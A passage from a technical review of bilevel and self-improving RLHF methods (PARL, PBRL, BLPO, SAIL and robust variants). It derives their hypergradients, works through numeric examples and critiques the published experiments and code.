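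$$\left(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\right)^{\!\top} g,\qquad g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\phi\,\nabla_\theta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

with $g$ evaluated at $\theta=\theta^*(\phi)$.

What remains is $d\theta^*/d\phi$, the change in the fully trained policy when the reward model changes slightly. No one has a formula for $\theta^*(\phi)$ in a large network, but implicit differentiation makes one unnecessary. At the optimum, the policy's gradient is zero, so $\nabla_\theta V(\phi,\theta^*(\phi))=0$. This holds for every $\phi$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\phi$ must also be zero:

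$$\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V+\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V.$$

Substituting this into the second term gives the full hypergradient:

$$\frac{dF}{d\phi}=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\,\ell_\phi\big]\;-\;\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V\big)^{\!\top}\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\big)^{-1}g.$$

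The vector $g$ measures how the reward model's average loss changes if the policy's parameters move while the reward model stays the same. It points towards policies whose pairs the reward model predicts badly.

The mixed second derivative $\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V$ measures how much each reward parameter in $\phi$ affects the gradient of $V$ for each policy parameter in $\theta$. It equals the covariance, over the policy's responses, between the derivative of a response's reward score with respect to $\phi$ and the derivative of its log-probability with respect to $\theta$. If a reward parameter shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, this covariance is zero and the parameter has no effect on the policy gradient for that prompt.

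The matrix $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V$ is the Hessian of the policy's objective, which describes how sharply the objective curves around its maximum. Its inverse determines how far the optimum moves when the objective's gradient changes. The flatter the objective is near its maximum, the farther a given change in the gradient moves the optimum.

### The hypergradient in the three-length example

The example with answers of one, two or three sentences is small enough that we can calculate every factor. Here $\phi$ is the score per sentence, $w$. The policy also has one parameter, $\theta$, if each extra sentence multiplies an answer's odds by $e^\theta$ relative to the reference policy. The derivative of the policy's objective is then $(w-\beta\theta)$ times the variance of the answer length. It is zero at $\theta^*=w/\beta$, which agrees with the closed form for the optimal policy.

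At the stable point, $w=0.19$ and $\beta=0.2$, the factors are as follows.

| Factor | What it is here | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refitting term | Slope of the loss with the pairs held fixed | 0.00 |
| $g$ | Slope of the loss as the policy writes longer answers | 0.021 |
| Mixed second derivative | Variance of the answer length | 0.354 |
| Hessian | Minus $\beta$ times that variance | −0.071 |
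| $d\theta^*/dw$ | $1/\beta$ | 5 |
| Extra term | $5\times g$ | 0.10 |

Ordinary refitting stops here because the slope it follows is zero. The hypergradient is 0.10, so a leader keeps lowering $w$ until $w$ reaches the performative optimum at 0.12. A lower $w$ makes three-sentence answers rarer, and those answers appear in the pairs the reward model predicts worst.

The variance cancels in this example, but the cancellation may fail when the mixed derivative and the Hessian are estimated from samples. After the collapse to one-sentence answers at $w=-1.59$, the variance of the length is about 0.0002, so a sample of 1,000 responses has an 80% chance of containing only one-sentence answers. In that case, both estimates are zero, and the formula divides zero by zero.

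The formula also assumes that the policy trains to its optimum in every round. If each round covers only a quarter of the distance to the optimum, a unit change in $w$ moves the next policy by $0.25/\beta=1.25$ instead of 5. Language-model training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the formula can greatly overstate how much the next batch of pairs will change.

### The A-PARL algorithm

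Chakraborty and colleagues turn the derivation into an algorithm, A-PARL, which repeats these steps for $T$ rounds:

1. Hold the reward model fixed and take $K$ policy-gradient steps against it, sampling a set of trajectories for each step.
2. Treat the resulting parameters $\theta^K$ as if they were the optimum $\theta^*(\phi)$.
3. Sample pairs of trajectories from this policy, label them, and estimate both terms of the hypergradient.
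4. Move the reward parameters one step along the hypergradient, and return to the first step.

Conventional RLHF trains the reward model for many steps between policy updates, whereas A-PARL brings the policy close to its new optimum after every reward model step. This may be practical for a robot in a fast simulator. But a language model's reward model takes about 1,560 steps to pass once through 100,000 comparisons in batches of 64, and A-PARL as written would need more policy training and new labels after each step.

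The convergence theorem for A-PARL assumes exact gradients and second derivatives, so it does not account for the errors from estimating them on a finite number of trajectories.

The published formula for the Hessian is also incomplete. It averages the reward times the second derivative of $\log\pi$, but differentiating the policy gradient gives another term, the reward times the outer product of the gradient of $\log\pi$ with itself. Without that term, adding 10 points to every run's reward would change the calculated Hessian, even though this changes neither the policy gradient nor the optimal policy. An implementation based on the published equations needs to include the missing term.

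### Why the inverse Hessian is out of reach

A policy with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, which would fill two million terabytes at two bytes each. Inverting it would take about $10^{27}$ operations, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A processor that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second would take about 30,000 years, and A-PARL requires a new inverse for every reward update.

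Computing the hypergradient requires only one vector, $v$, which is the inverse Hessian times $g$. The conjugate gradient method finds $v$ by solving the equation Hessian times $v$ equals $g$, using a series of Hessian-vector products. Automatic differentiation can calculate each product with compute comparable to a few ordinary gradients and without forming the Hessian, so memory is no longer an obstacle.

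Conjugate gradient can still be inaccurate for neural networks. It works well when the curvature is similar in all directions, but neural networks typically have a few directions with large curvature and many that are almost flat. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, tested conjugate gradient on 100 small neural networks. Its mean error consistently fell outside the interquartile range because occasional huge errors dominated the average. One such error during training can ruin a working reward model.

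Another option is to unroll the policy's training, which means recording every step and differentiating through them all. This avoids inverting the Hessian and gives the correct gradient even when the policy's training stops early. But it requires a copy of the policy's parameters from each step. For a billion-parameter policy at two bytes per parameter, 1,000 steps would take two terabytes for the parameters alone. Prakash and colleagues add that earlier work found unrolling unstable.

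### What the robot experiments show

Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on simulated robots. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling. In DoorOpen and ButtonPress, a robot arm has to open a door or press a button whose position varies.

Simulated teachers, used in place of people, compared pairs of trajectories by their true reward. Their choices were somewhat random and occasionally mistaken, and they tended to give later moments more weight. One baseline was PEBBLE, a 2021 method that pre-trains the robot without rewards and rescores its past experience whenever the reward model changes. The other was PEBBLE with SURF, which adds augmented data and machine-generated labels. A robot trained on the true reward served as the upper limit.

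On average over five seeds, A-PARL came close to that limit sooner than either baseline. It reduced the number of samples required to solve a task by up to 63%. After 500,000 steps in DoorOpen, the robot arm trained with A-PARL opened the door while the one trained with PEBBLE got stuck, so at least in that case the higher return reflected the intended behaviour.

The comparison with SURF is weaker than the one with plain PEBBLE because SURF's performance depends heavily on how much augmented data it receives, and Chakraborty and colleagues limited that amount to make the comparison fairer. They acknowledge that more and better augmentation could improve SURF's performance significantly. Their appendix lists a fourth environment, Cheetah, which does not appear in the main comparison.

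A larger problem is that the experiments do not show that the extra term caused the improvement. The implementation used TorchOpt, a library for differentiating through optimisation, with "first-order approximate algorithms", but the paper does not specify which derivatives these algorithms approximated. The extra term contains two second derivatives of the policy's objective, so an approximation that dropped them would also drop the extra term, leaving ordinary refitting on a different schedule. The paper does not report the obvious control, which is to run the same code with the extra term set to zero.

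The tests also leave out most of what makes the problem hard for language models. The policies were small networks, no people gave feedback, and the policy objective had no KL penalty towards a pre-trained model. The true return measures whether the robot succeeded, but not whether the reward model became more accurate on the current policy's pairs. The results are a good reason to try the idea on a language model, but they don't indicate how large the benefit would be.

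### Charging for an untrained policy

One way to avoid the inverse Hessian is to stop requiring that the policy be exactly optimal. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, let the policy depart from its optimum and add a charge for the reward it gives up. With $\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta)$ for the average Bradley–Terry loss on pairs from $\pi_\theta$, the new objective is

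$$\min_{\phi,\theta}\;F_\lambda(\phi,\theta)=\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta)+\lambda\Big[\max_{\theta'}V(\phi,\theta')-V(\phi,\theta)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is zero if the policy is optimal for the current reward model and positive otherwise. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Both sets of parameters now minimise a single function, so we can update each set without differentiating through the other's training.

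The gradient for the policy is $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}-\lambda\nabla_\theta V$. The first term steers the policy slightly towards responses that the reward model can compare accurately, and the second is ordinary policy training.

The gradient for the reward model appears to require the derivative of a maximum, $\max_{\theta'}V(\phi,\theta')$. At the maximum, though, a small change in $\theta'$ has no first-order effect on $V$, so one can hold the best policy fixed and differentiate only with respect to $\phi$. For a language model, this gives

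$$\nabla_\phi F_\lambda=\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}+\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is a policy trained to be nearly optimal for $r_\phi$. The formula contains only first derivatives. Compared with ordinary refitting, it lowers the scores of responses that $\hat\pi$ gives more often than $\pi_\theta$ and raises the scores of those that it gives less often.

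This difference between two policies replaces the mixed derivative and the inverse Hessian. If the policy is at the minimum of $F_\lambda$ for the current $\phi$, its displacement from $\theta^*$ is approximately the inverse Hessian times $g$, divided by $\lambda$. Subtracting the reward gradients at the two policies multiplies that displacement by the mixed derivative, and the factor $\lambda$ in front cancels the division. The result is the extra term in PARL's hypergradient, up to an error that shrinks as $\lambda$ grows.

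In the three-length example with $w=0.19$ and $\lambda=10$, the policy that maximises the reward writes 1.728 sentences on average, and the policy that minimises $F_\lambda$ writes 1.718. Multiplying the difference by $\lambda$ gives 0.10, which equals the extra term in the table.

In the example, the two averages differ by only 0.010 sentences, which is hard to measure. A team with independent samples would need about 27,000 responses from each policy to make that difference equal to two standard errors. A larger $\lambda$ makes the approximation more accurate, but it also brings the two policies closer together and makes the difference harder to measure.

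Shen and colleagues prove that minimising $F_\lambda$ approximately solves the original problem. If the upper-level loss is between $-C/2$ and $C/2$ and $\lambda$ is at least $C/\delta$, the resulting policy falls short of the best achievable reward objective by at most $\delta$. Halving the permitted shortfall therefore means doubling $\lambda$. Their algorithm, penalty-based bilevel reinforcement learning (PBRL), must then take smaller steps, and the number of iterations grows roughly in proportion to $\lambda$.

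They also propose a Bellman penalty, which measures the shortfall action by action at each state, using the best value achievable after each action. The two penalties differ in games and robotics, where an action affects later states, but are the same if a language model's whole response is treated as a single action.

In that case, the penalty also simplifies, because the closed form from the start of the report implies that the shortfall equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for $r_\phi$. The method thus penalises $\pi_\theta$ for diverging from $\pi^*$. SAIL uses the same closed form to eliminate the lower level.

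PBRL does not use the closed form. In each iteration, it trains $\hat\pi$ to near-optimality under the current reward model, computes the penalty's gradient, and updates the reward model and $\pi_\theta$ together. It therefore has to keep two policies and continue training $\hat\pi$ after every reward update. This requires far less computation than inverting a Hessian, but still a lot when the policies are large language models.

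Shen and colleagues compared PBRL with the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues on three Atari games, using the true game score to label pairs. In Seaquest, the two methods reached similar final scores, though the older method was less stable. In BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, PBRL reached higher best scores and performed comparably to an agent trained on the true reward. The paper plots these results but does not tabulate final scores, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is.

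A second experiment used ten randomly generated games with 100 states, in which one player leads and another responds. The leader earned more reward with PBRL than with a method in which each player followed only its own gradient, and the follower still reached its best response. This supports the claim that the penalty recovers the leader's advantage. These games have no preference labels or reward learning, so the Atari results are the relevant ones for RLHF, though the Atari agents started without a pre-trained model.

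### Approximating the inverse from a few columns

Prakash and colleagues keep the inverse Hessian but approximate it with the Nyström method. They pick $q$ columns of the Hessian at random and use them to reconstruct the rest. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the follower's loss, $C$ the matrix of the chosen columns, and $M$ the small $q\times q$ block where those columns meet the matching rows. The approximation is $H\approx C M^{\dagger} C^{\top}$, where $M^{\dagger}$ is a generalised inverse of $M$. Adding a small constant $\alpha$ to the diagonal makes the approximation invertible, and a standard matrix identity gives

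$$\big(CM^{\dagger}C^{\top}+\alpha I\big)^{-1}=\frac{1}{\alpha}I-\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\,C\Big(M+\frac{1}{\alpha}C^{\top}C\Big)^{-1}C^{\top}.$$

The only matrix left to invert on the right is $q\times q$, and the experiments use $q=5$. At that $q$, $C$ would hold five billion numbers for a billion-parameter policy, or ten gigabytes at two bytes each, and computing each column would take one Hessian-vector product.

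A few columns can be enough because the Hessian of a neural network often has only a few directions with substantial curvature. In the remaining directions, $\alpha$ determines the result. For a direction with curvature $c$, the regularised formula replaces the exact inverse $1/c$ with $1/(c+\alpha)$. In the three-length example, $c$ is 0.071 at the stable point. With $\alpha=0.01$, the calculated response of the policy to $w$ falls from 5 to 4.4, a modest error. With $\alpha=50$, it falls to 0.007, and the extra term practically disappears.

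Prakash and colleagues used $\alpha=50$, although on networks whose curvature has a different scale. Earlier methods based on conjugate gradient needed $\alpha=500$ in one case and $\alpha=10{,}000$ in another to remain stable. Prakash and colleagues also limited the size of the hypergradient relative to the ordinary gradient. It is therefore unclear how much curvature information remains after these safeguards. In an earlier experiment that they cite, replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix worked as well as conjugate gradient.

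The experiments use a different pair of learners, with a policy as the leader and PPO's value network as the follower. Bilevel policy optimisation (BLPO) updates the value network several times for each policy update, then moves the policy along the Nyström hypergradient. The reward is fixed and known, so the experiments do not include a reward model learning from preferences.

Over 15 seeds per task, BLPO beat PPO on most of the simulated control tasks and matched it on the others. It learned significantly better policies in Walker2D and Hopper, where the robot can always improve by moving further, and needed fewer samples on two pendulum tasks. On easy tasks such as Acrobot, PPO already found near-optimal policies.

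The ablations are more informative than PARL's comparisons because they separate the effect of the hypergradient from that of the extra follower updates. The full method outperformed extra updates alone on some tasks and did at least as well on the rest. Giving the two networks different learning rates without the extra updates also fell short of the full method. Nyström matched or outperformed conjugate gradient on every task and ran faster. BLPO was slower than PPO on simple tasks, but the difference narrowed where the simulator took up most of the running time.

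Applying the method to PARL would make the approximation harder. A value network's squared-error loss has relatively well-behaved curvature. In PARL, the follower is the policy, and its Hessian is averaged over sampled responses and may have both positive and negative curvature away from the optimum. The networks in the BLPO tests had only two hidden layers of 64 units. The convergence theorem, as stated, requires a number of columns proportional to the size of the Hessian, which is far more than five. Prakash and colleagues name RLHF as a possible application if the method scales. A first test could calculate the exact hypergradient for a small reward model and policy, then check whether five columns reproduce its direction as the policy's responses become less varied.

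## Reducing the bilevel problem to a single preference loss

PARL, PBRL and BLPO all use computation to estimate how the follower responds to a change in the leader. For a language model with a KL penalty, the closed form for the optimal policy already gives this response. *SAIL*, which Ding and colleagues released in June 2024 and presented at an ICML workshop that year, uses this closed form to eliminate the lower level. The result is the DPO loss, except that the response pairs come from the policy being trained.

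### The substitution

SAIL starts from PARL's problem, which is to find the reward model with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of responses sampled from the policy that is optimal for that reward model. A preference oracle (people, or a stronger model in their place) decides which response in each pair is $y_w$.

The upper level searches over reward functions. Because the closed form runs backwards, the search can go over policies instead. Any policy $\pi_\theta$ is the exact optimum for the reward $s_\theta(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$, where $s_\theta$ is the log-ratio score from DPO. In the loss, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

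$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[F_\theta\big],\qquad F_\theta=\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

$F_\theta$ is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, so it is never positive.

The substitution is exact only if the lower level is solved to its optimum. SAIL satisfies this by construction because it computes the reward from the policy instead of using a separate reward model. But a team that trains a separate reward model and stops PPO early has a different bilevel problem, which SAIL doesn't solve.

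The policy class must also contain the optimal policy for every reward function the upper level may choose. Otherwise, the single-level problem searches a smaller set of rewards than the original. Ding and colleagues train low-rank adapters, which add a small number of trainable parameters to a frozen model, so their policy class contains only some of the optimal policies. The single-level problem ties the reward model's capacity to the policy's, so a team can no longer enlarge one without the other.

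### The three parts of the gradient

The parameters $\theta$ affect $J$ through the scores and through the pairs. Differentiating both, with the same identity for the derivative of a probability as in PARL, gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta F_\theta\big]}_{T_2:\ \text{DPO}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[F_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]}_{T_1:\ \text{sampling}}.$$

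The logarithm turns the product in $T_1$ into a sum, with one gradient for each response. The June 2024 version misprints this sum, repeating the winning response's gradient and omitting the losing response's. Vibhu Agrawal, a co-author of SAIL, gives the correct formula in a master's paper.

$T_1$ is an ordinary policy gradient with $F_\theta$ as the reward. For the sky prompt with β = 1, response A scores 1 higher than B. If the labeller picks A, $T_2$ pushes A's log-probability up with a strength of 0.27 and B's down by the same amount. $F_\theta$ is −0.31, so $T_1$ pushes both down by 0.31. At full weight, the combined step lowers the probability of the winning response.

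Much of that push is noise. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy and $F_\theta$ is −0.69 for every pair. The true value of $T_1$ is then zero, but an estimate from a sample still lowers the probability of every response in it. Subtracting a constant from $F_\theta$, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, removes this noise without changing the estimate's average. With −0.69 subtracted, $T_1$ raises the probability of both responses when the policy's scores predicted the label better than chance, and lowers it otherwise. The code in SAIL's appendix does not subtract a constant.

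$F_\theta$ is high when the scores of the two responses are far apart and the label agrees with them, so $T_1$ encourages pairs with different scores. Ding and colleagues interpret $T_1$ as encouragement to generate pairs that are "as diverse as possible", which is only partly right, because two very different explanations of equal quality have similar scores and $T_1$ does not encourage such pairs.

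In the three-length example, SAIL reproduces PARL's hypergradient without second derivatives. At the stable point, $T_2$ is zero, and $T_1$, converted from the policy's parameter to $w$, gives the same slope of the loss as before. After the collapse to one-sentence answers, a sample without any longer answers gives an estimate close to zero, whereas PARL's formula would divide zero by zero. Training stalls, which is safer than a huge erroneous step but does not bring the longer answers back.

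Nothing guarantees that $J$ is strongly concave, and Wu and colleagues therefore add a regulariser to it in a variant called SAIL-RevKL.

### When the policy labels its own responses

To do without a preference oracle, SAIL can let the policy label pairs. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the policy's own scores imply a probability that one response beats the other, $p_\theta=\sigma(s_\theta(x,y_1)-s_\theta(x,y_2))$. Ding and colleagues mix labels drawn from $p_\theta$ with labels from an offline dataset. The labels now depend on θ too, which adds a third term to the gradient. Averaged over the pairs that the policy labels, it is

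$$T_3=\mathbb{E}\big[F_\theta\,\nabla_\theta F_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac12F_\theta^2\big].$$

On these pairs, the DPO term averages to zero. If the policy's scores imply that A wins 73% of the time, then 73% of the labels it draws favour A, and each pushes the score gap up by 0.27. The other 27% favour B, and each pushes the gap down by 0.73. These cancel on average, as they should, because the policy's own labels contain no information about what people prefer.

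$T_3$ doesn't cancel. In the same example, its average push on the gap is +0.20. The push is positive whenever A is ahead and negative whenever B is, so $T_3$ makes the policy more confident in whatever order it already has. For a single pair that people would put 1 point apart, replacing 40% of the labels with the policy's own and giving $T_3$ a coefficient of 0.2 moves the final gap to about 1.15. If the policy supplied all the labels, the objective would contain no human judgement, and a confident wrong order would score as well as a confident right one.

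### DDP, DPP and DPR

SAIL has three variants, each named with letters for the sources of its prompts, responses and preferences. The prompts always come from the dataset (D).

| Variant | Responses | Labels | Added terms | Source of extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | Dataset | Policy | $T_3$ | Almost none |
| DPP | Policy | Policy | $T_1$ and $T_3$ | Generating responses |
| DPR | Policy | Frozen reward model | $T_1$ | Generating and scoring responses |

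All three still train mainly on the original dataset. A mixing weight $m$ sets the share of pairs from the new source, and a coefficient $c$ scales the added terms. One update, with the terms as derived above, looks like this:

```
draw a batch of labelled pairs from the dataset
for each pair, with probability m:
    DPP, DPR:  replace both responses with new samples from the policy
    DDP, DPP:  draw a new label from the policy's own probability p
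    DPR:       take the label from the frozen reward model

for each pair (x, y_w, y_l) in the batch:
    F = log sigmoid(s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l))
    objective = F                                      # T2
    if the policy generated the responses:
        objective += c * constant(F)
                       * (log pi(y_w|x) + log pi(y_l|x))   # T1
    if the policy supplied the label:
        objective += c * F^2 / 2                       # T3

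take one gradient step that raises the batch's mean objective
```

Here `constant(F)` means that the program uses the value of F but does not differentiate it.

DDP never generates a response, so it cannot correct a stale reward model. DPR is the closest of the three to online RLHF, but its reward model is frozen, so it can only pass on what that model learned from earlier labels. Both DPP and DPR refit the policy's implicit reward at every step.

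### Results on Qwen, Phi-3 and Llama-3

Ding and colleagues first tuned the variants on Qwen1.5-0.5B, using 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each response with the dataset's preferred response. The table compares the best setting of each variant with standard DPO.

| Variant | $m$ | $c$ | Win rate (points) | Reward-model score | Implicit reward margin | Added training time |
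|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | 0.4 | 0.2 | +3.9 | +0.5 | +0.45 | 12% |
| DPP | 0.3 | 0.2 | +11.6 | +3.6 | +0.03 | 86% |
| DPR | 0.3 | 0.3 | +11.4 | +6.3 | +0.03 | 189% |

The win rate is the most useful of these measures. The reward model that scored the responses also labelled pairs for DPR, so we would expect DPR to lead on that score even if its policy had only learned to produce responses that this model rates highly. The implicit margin is the gap between the policy's own scores for the winning and losing responses in the test data. DDP widens this margin most but gains least in win rate, which Ding and colleagues suspect is due to overfitting to responses like those in the dataset. The push from $T_3$ towards confidence would have the same effect.

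DPP became unstable and performed worse with a mixing weight above 0.3 or a coefficient above 0.4. These limits matter for the self-improvement claim because they mean DPP worked only while most of each batch still came from the labelled dataset.

The settings above are also the best of a large sweep, which somewhat inflates each variant's results. Ding and colleagues then ran a cleaner test, using the selected settings to train Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion) on UltraFeedback, a general dataset with 64,000 prompts. In this table, a win means that GPT-4 scored the response higher than the dataset's preferred response. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 Turbo grades out of 10.

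| Training | Phi-3 win rate | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 win rate | Llama-3 MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 31.3% | 8.26 | 34.0% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.2% | 8.44 | 39.1% | 8.05 |
| DDP | 40.9% | 8.15 | 36.4% | 8.08 |
| DPP | 46.7% | 8.55 | 50.4% | 8.33 |
| DPR | 42.3% | 8.37 | 47.2% | 8.61 |

DPP and DPR beat DPO's win rate by 8 to 13 points on both models. DDP did so only on Phi-3 and fell below DPO on Llama-3.

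The MT-Bench scores are mixed. Both models scored slightly lower after DDP than before it, and DPR scored below DPO on Phi-3. All the trained versions of Phi-3 scored lower on the second turn than the starting model, which scored 8.51 compared with 7.93 for DPP. DPP's higher average comes entirely from the first turn. Ding and colleagues attribute the small gains and occasional declines partly to the careful tuning that both models had already received. With 80 questions and no error bars, differences of a tenth of a point are too small to interpret.

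### Did the added gradient cause the gains?

The comparison with DPO cannot settle this, because the DPO baseline is offline. Besides adding $T_1$, DPP trains on new responses, and DPR trains on new responses labelled by a reward model of about 7 billion parameters. Either change could raise the win rate without $T_1$. DDP is the only variant that keeps the old responses, and it has the weakest results.

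The obvious baseline is iterative DPO, which generates new pairs from the current policy, has them labelled and continues training with the ordinary DPO loss. The abstract claims a significant improvement over "state-of-the-art iterative RLHF methods", but the June 2024 experiments omit iterative DPO from the main baselines because of the compute it needs. That is not a strong reason, since DPR takes almost three times as long as DPO.

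An even simpler control is to run DPP or DPR with the same mixing weight and the coefficient set to zero. Ding and colleagues plot a sweep over both settings but tabulate only the best combinations, so their tables do not isolate the coefficient's effect.

The three-length example shows why this control matters. Taking small steps on fresh pairs with only $T_2$ leads to the stable point. Adding $T_1$ at full weight leads instead to the performative optimum, where the mean true reward is slightly lower. The improvement over the reference policy therefore comes from the fresh data and small steps, not from $T_1$.

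The sample code for $T_1$ in SAIL's appendix also departs from the derivation by dividing $F_\theta$ by the log-probability of the response. Both numbers are negative, so the division changes the sign as well as the size. For a response with a log-probability of −200, an $F_\theta$ of −0.5 and a coefficient of 0.2, the formula pushes the log-probability down with a strength of 0.1, while the printed code pushes it up with a strength of 0.0005. If the experiments ran this code, $T_1$ was nearly absent from them, and the gains of DPP and DPR came from elsewhere. The printed code for $T_3$ does match its formula. Implementing $T_1$ from the equation and checking its sign on a single pair would avoid the error.

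Other work shows that self-labelling can help without SAIL's derivation. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2025) ranks responses by the policy's own log-ratio scores, corrects for length and replays earlier data. It reports gains of more than 8 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for every base model tested, with no external feedback. Ko and colleagues (2025), in *SeRA*, also extend the preference data with implicit rewards from updated policies, and use the same rewards to select training examples. These results make DPP's gains believable, but make it less likely that $T_1$ is responsible for them.

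Agrawal's master's paper comes closest to the missing comparison. Agrawal trains GPT-2 in rounds, with both DPO and SAIL learning from pairs that the model generated in the previous round. The true reward is known, because a classifier scores the text's sentiment or toxicity, or a formula scores its overlap with the correct answer to a question. SAIL outperformed DPO on sentiment, with a coefficient on $T_1$ of about 0.3, and on question answering, with a coefficient of about 0.1.

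This is better evidence for the added gradient than the larger experiments, since both methods train on self-generated data. It is still thin, because the results appear only as curves for one small, old model. The pairs also come from the previous round's policy, while the formula for $T_1$ requires samples from the current one, so the term is only approximately correct after the first few steps of each round.

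### Unreliable labellers

SAIL assumes the oracle's labels are correct. In an online loop, a consistent bias in those labels can grow, because the policy learns to produce responses the bias favours. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, seek a policy that performs well under the worst plausible labeller. For each pair of responses, the true probability that one wins may differ from the observed probability by up to ρ, and the policy is evaluated under the differences that hurt it most.

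A worst case of this kind usually requires a second optimisation inside the first, but here it has a simple formula. Let $h_\theta$ be the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so that $\beta h_\theta$ is the score gap. Since $\log\sigma(z)-\log\sigma(-z)=z$, reversing a label changes the loss by exactly the size of the gap. An adversary who can shift the label's probability by ρ therefore adds ρ times the gap, and the robust loss is

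$$L_\rho(\theta)=L_{\mathrm{SAIL}}(\theta)+\rho\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,|h_\theta(x,y_1,y_2)|\,\big],$$

where $L_{\mathrm{SAIL}}=-J$. The formula holds for any policy with well-defined probabilities, although the analysis of the training algorithm needs a log-linear policy over a finite set of responses.

The penalty makes the policy less confident. If labellers prefer A 73% of the time and the pairs are held fixed, the ordinary loss is lowest at a gap of 1. With ρ = 0.075, the robust loss is lowest at 0.65, the gap that corresponds to a 66% preference. With this ρ, preferences between 50% and 57.5% give a gap of zero. Since $h_\theta$ is zero for every pair only when the policy equals the reference policy, the penalty adds to the KL term's pull towards the reference.

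Li and colleagues showed how strong that pull can be by giving a seven-parameter policy 12 fixed responses per prompt and biasing the labels towards a style feature wherever it conflicted with the true reward. The figures are averages over ten seeds for a bias of at most 0.075.

| Method | Loss under unbiased labels | Loss under worst-case labels | Mean $\lvert h_\theta\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
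| SAIL | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust SAIL | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |

The robust version had a lower worst-case loss in all ten seeds at all three levels of bias. But a policy that gives every pair a 50% chance has a loss of 0.6931, and the robust policy's mean $|h_\theta|$ was only 0.0025, so it had hardly moved from the reference. The biased labels affected it less because it learned almost nothing from them. Ordinary SAIL also learned little, with an average score gap of only 0.05 at β = 0.1.

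The experiment therefore confirms that the penalty reduces sensitivity to label errors, but it doesn't show that the penalty yields a better policy. Choosing ρ will be hard outside a simulation, because a team doesn't know how biased its labellers are. If ρ is too large, the penalty erases weak preferences along with the bias.

### Ranked lists instead of pairs

Labellers and reward models often rank several responses to a prompt. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend SAIL to such rankings with the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Let $\tau$ be a ranking of $K$ responses and $\tau_i$ the response in position $i$. The loss is

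$$\ell_{\mathrm{PL}}(\theta;\tau)=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{s_\theta(x,\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{s_\theta(x,\tau_j)}}.$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. The substitution works as before because $Z(x)$ cancels at every stage.

In the online algorithm, the current policy generates all $K$ responses, an oracle ranks them, and the policy takes one step on the loss. The sampling term contains the gradient of the log-probability of every response in the list. At the start of training, the loss is $\log K!$, which is 10.6 for eight responses and 0.69 for a pair, so subtracting a constant from it matters more here than in SAIL.

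Because rankings are noisy, Wu, Qian and colleagues allow the observed ranking to be replaced by any other with a total probability of up to ρ, and minimise the worst case:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}=(1-\rho)\,\ell_{\mathrm{PL}}(\theta;\tau_{\mathrm{observed}})+\rho\,\max_{\tau}\ell_{\mathrm{PL}}(\theta;\tau).$$

The ranking with the highest loss always lists the responses from lowest score to highest, so sorting the scores once finds it without a search through every possible ranking (40,320 for eight responses). With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the policy's ranking, from highest score to lowest, has a loss of 0.72, and the reverse ranking has a loss of 3.72. If the observed ranking matches the policy's and ρ = 0.1, the robust loss is 1.02.

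Like the pairwise penalty, the correction mainly prevents the policy from becoming overconfident. It reduces the influence of rankings that agree with the policy. A ranking that exactly reverses the policy's order is already the worst case and keeps its full loss, even if the labeller made a mistake, so the correction does not filter out bad labels.

In offline experiments, the correction largely preserved performance with clean labels and helped when the rankings were corrupted, most of all when severe noise affected the top positions. In online training with rankings from a reward model, it made longer lists more reliable and improved both the reward model's scores and the ratings of a separate GPT-4 judge. The GPT-4 ratings make this test more convincing than the seven-parameter experiment. The test supports the treatment of noisy rankings, but comparing results with and without the correction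 cannot show whether the sampling term helps.

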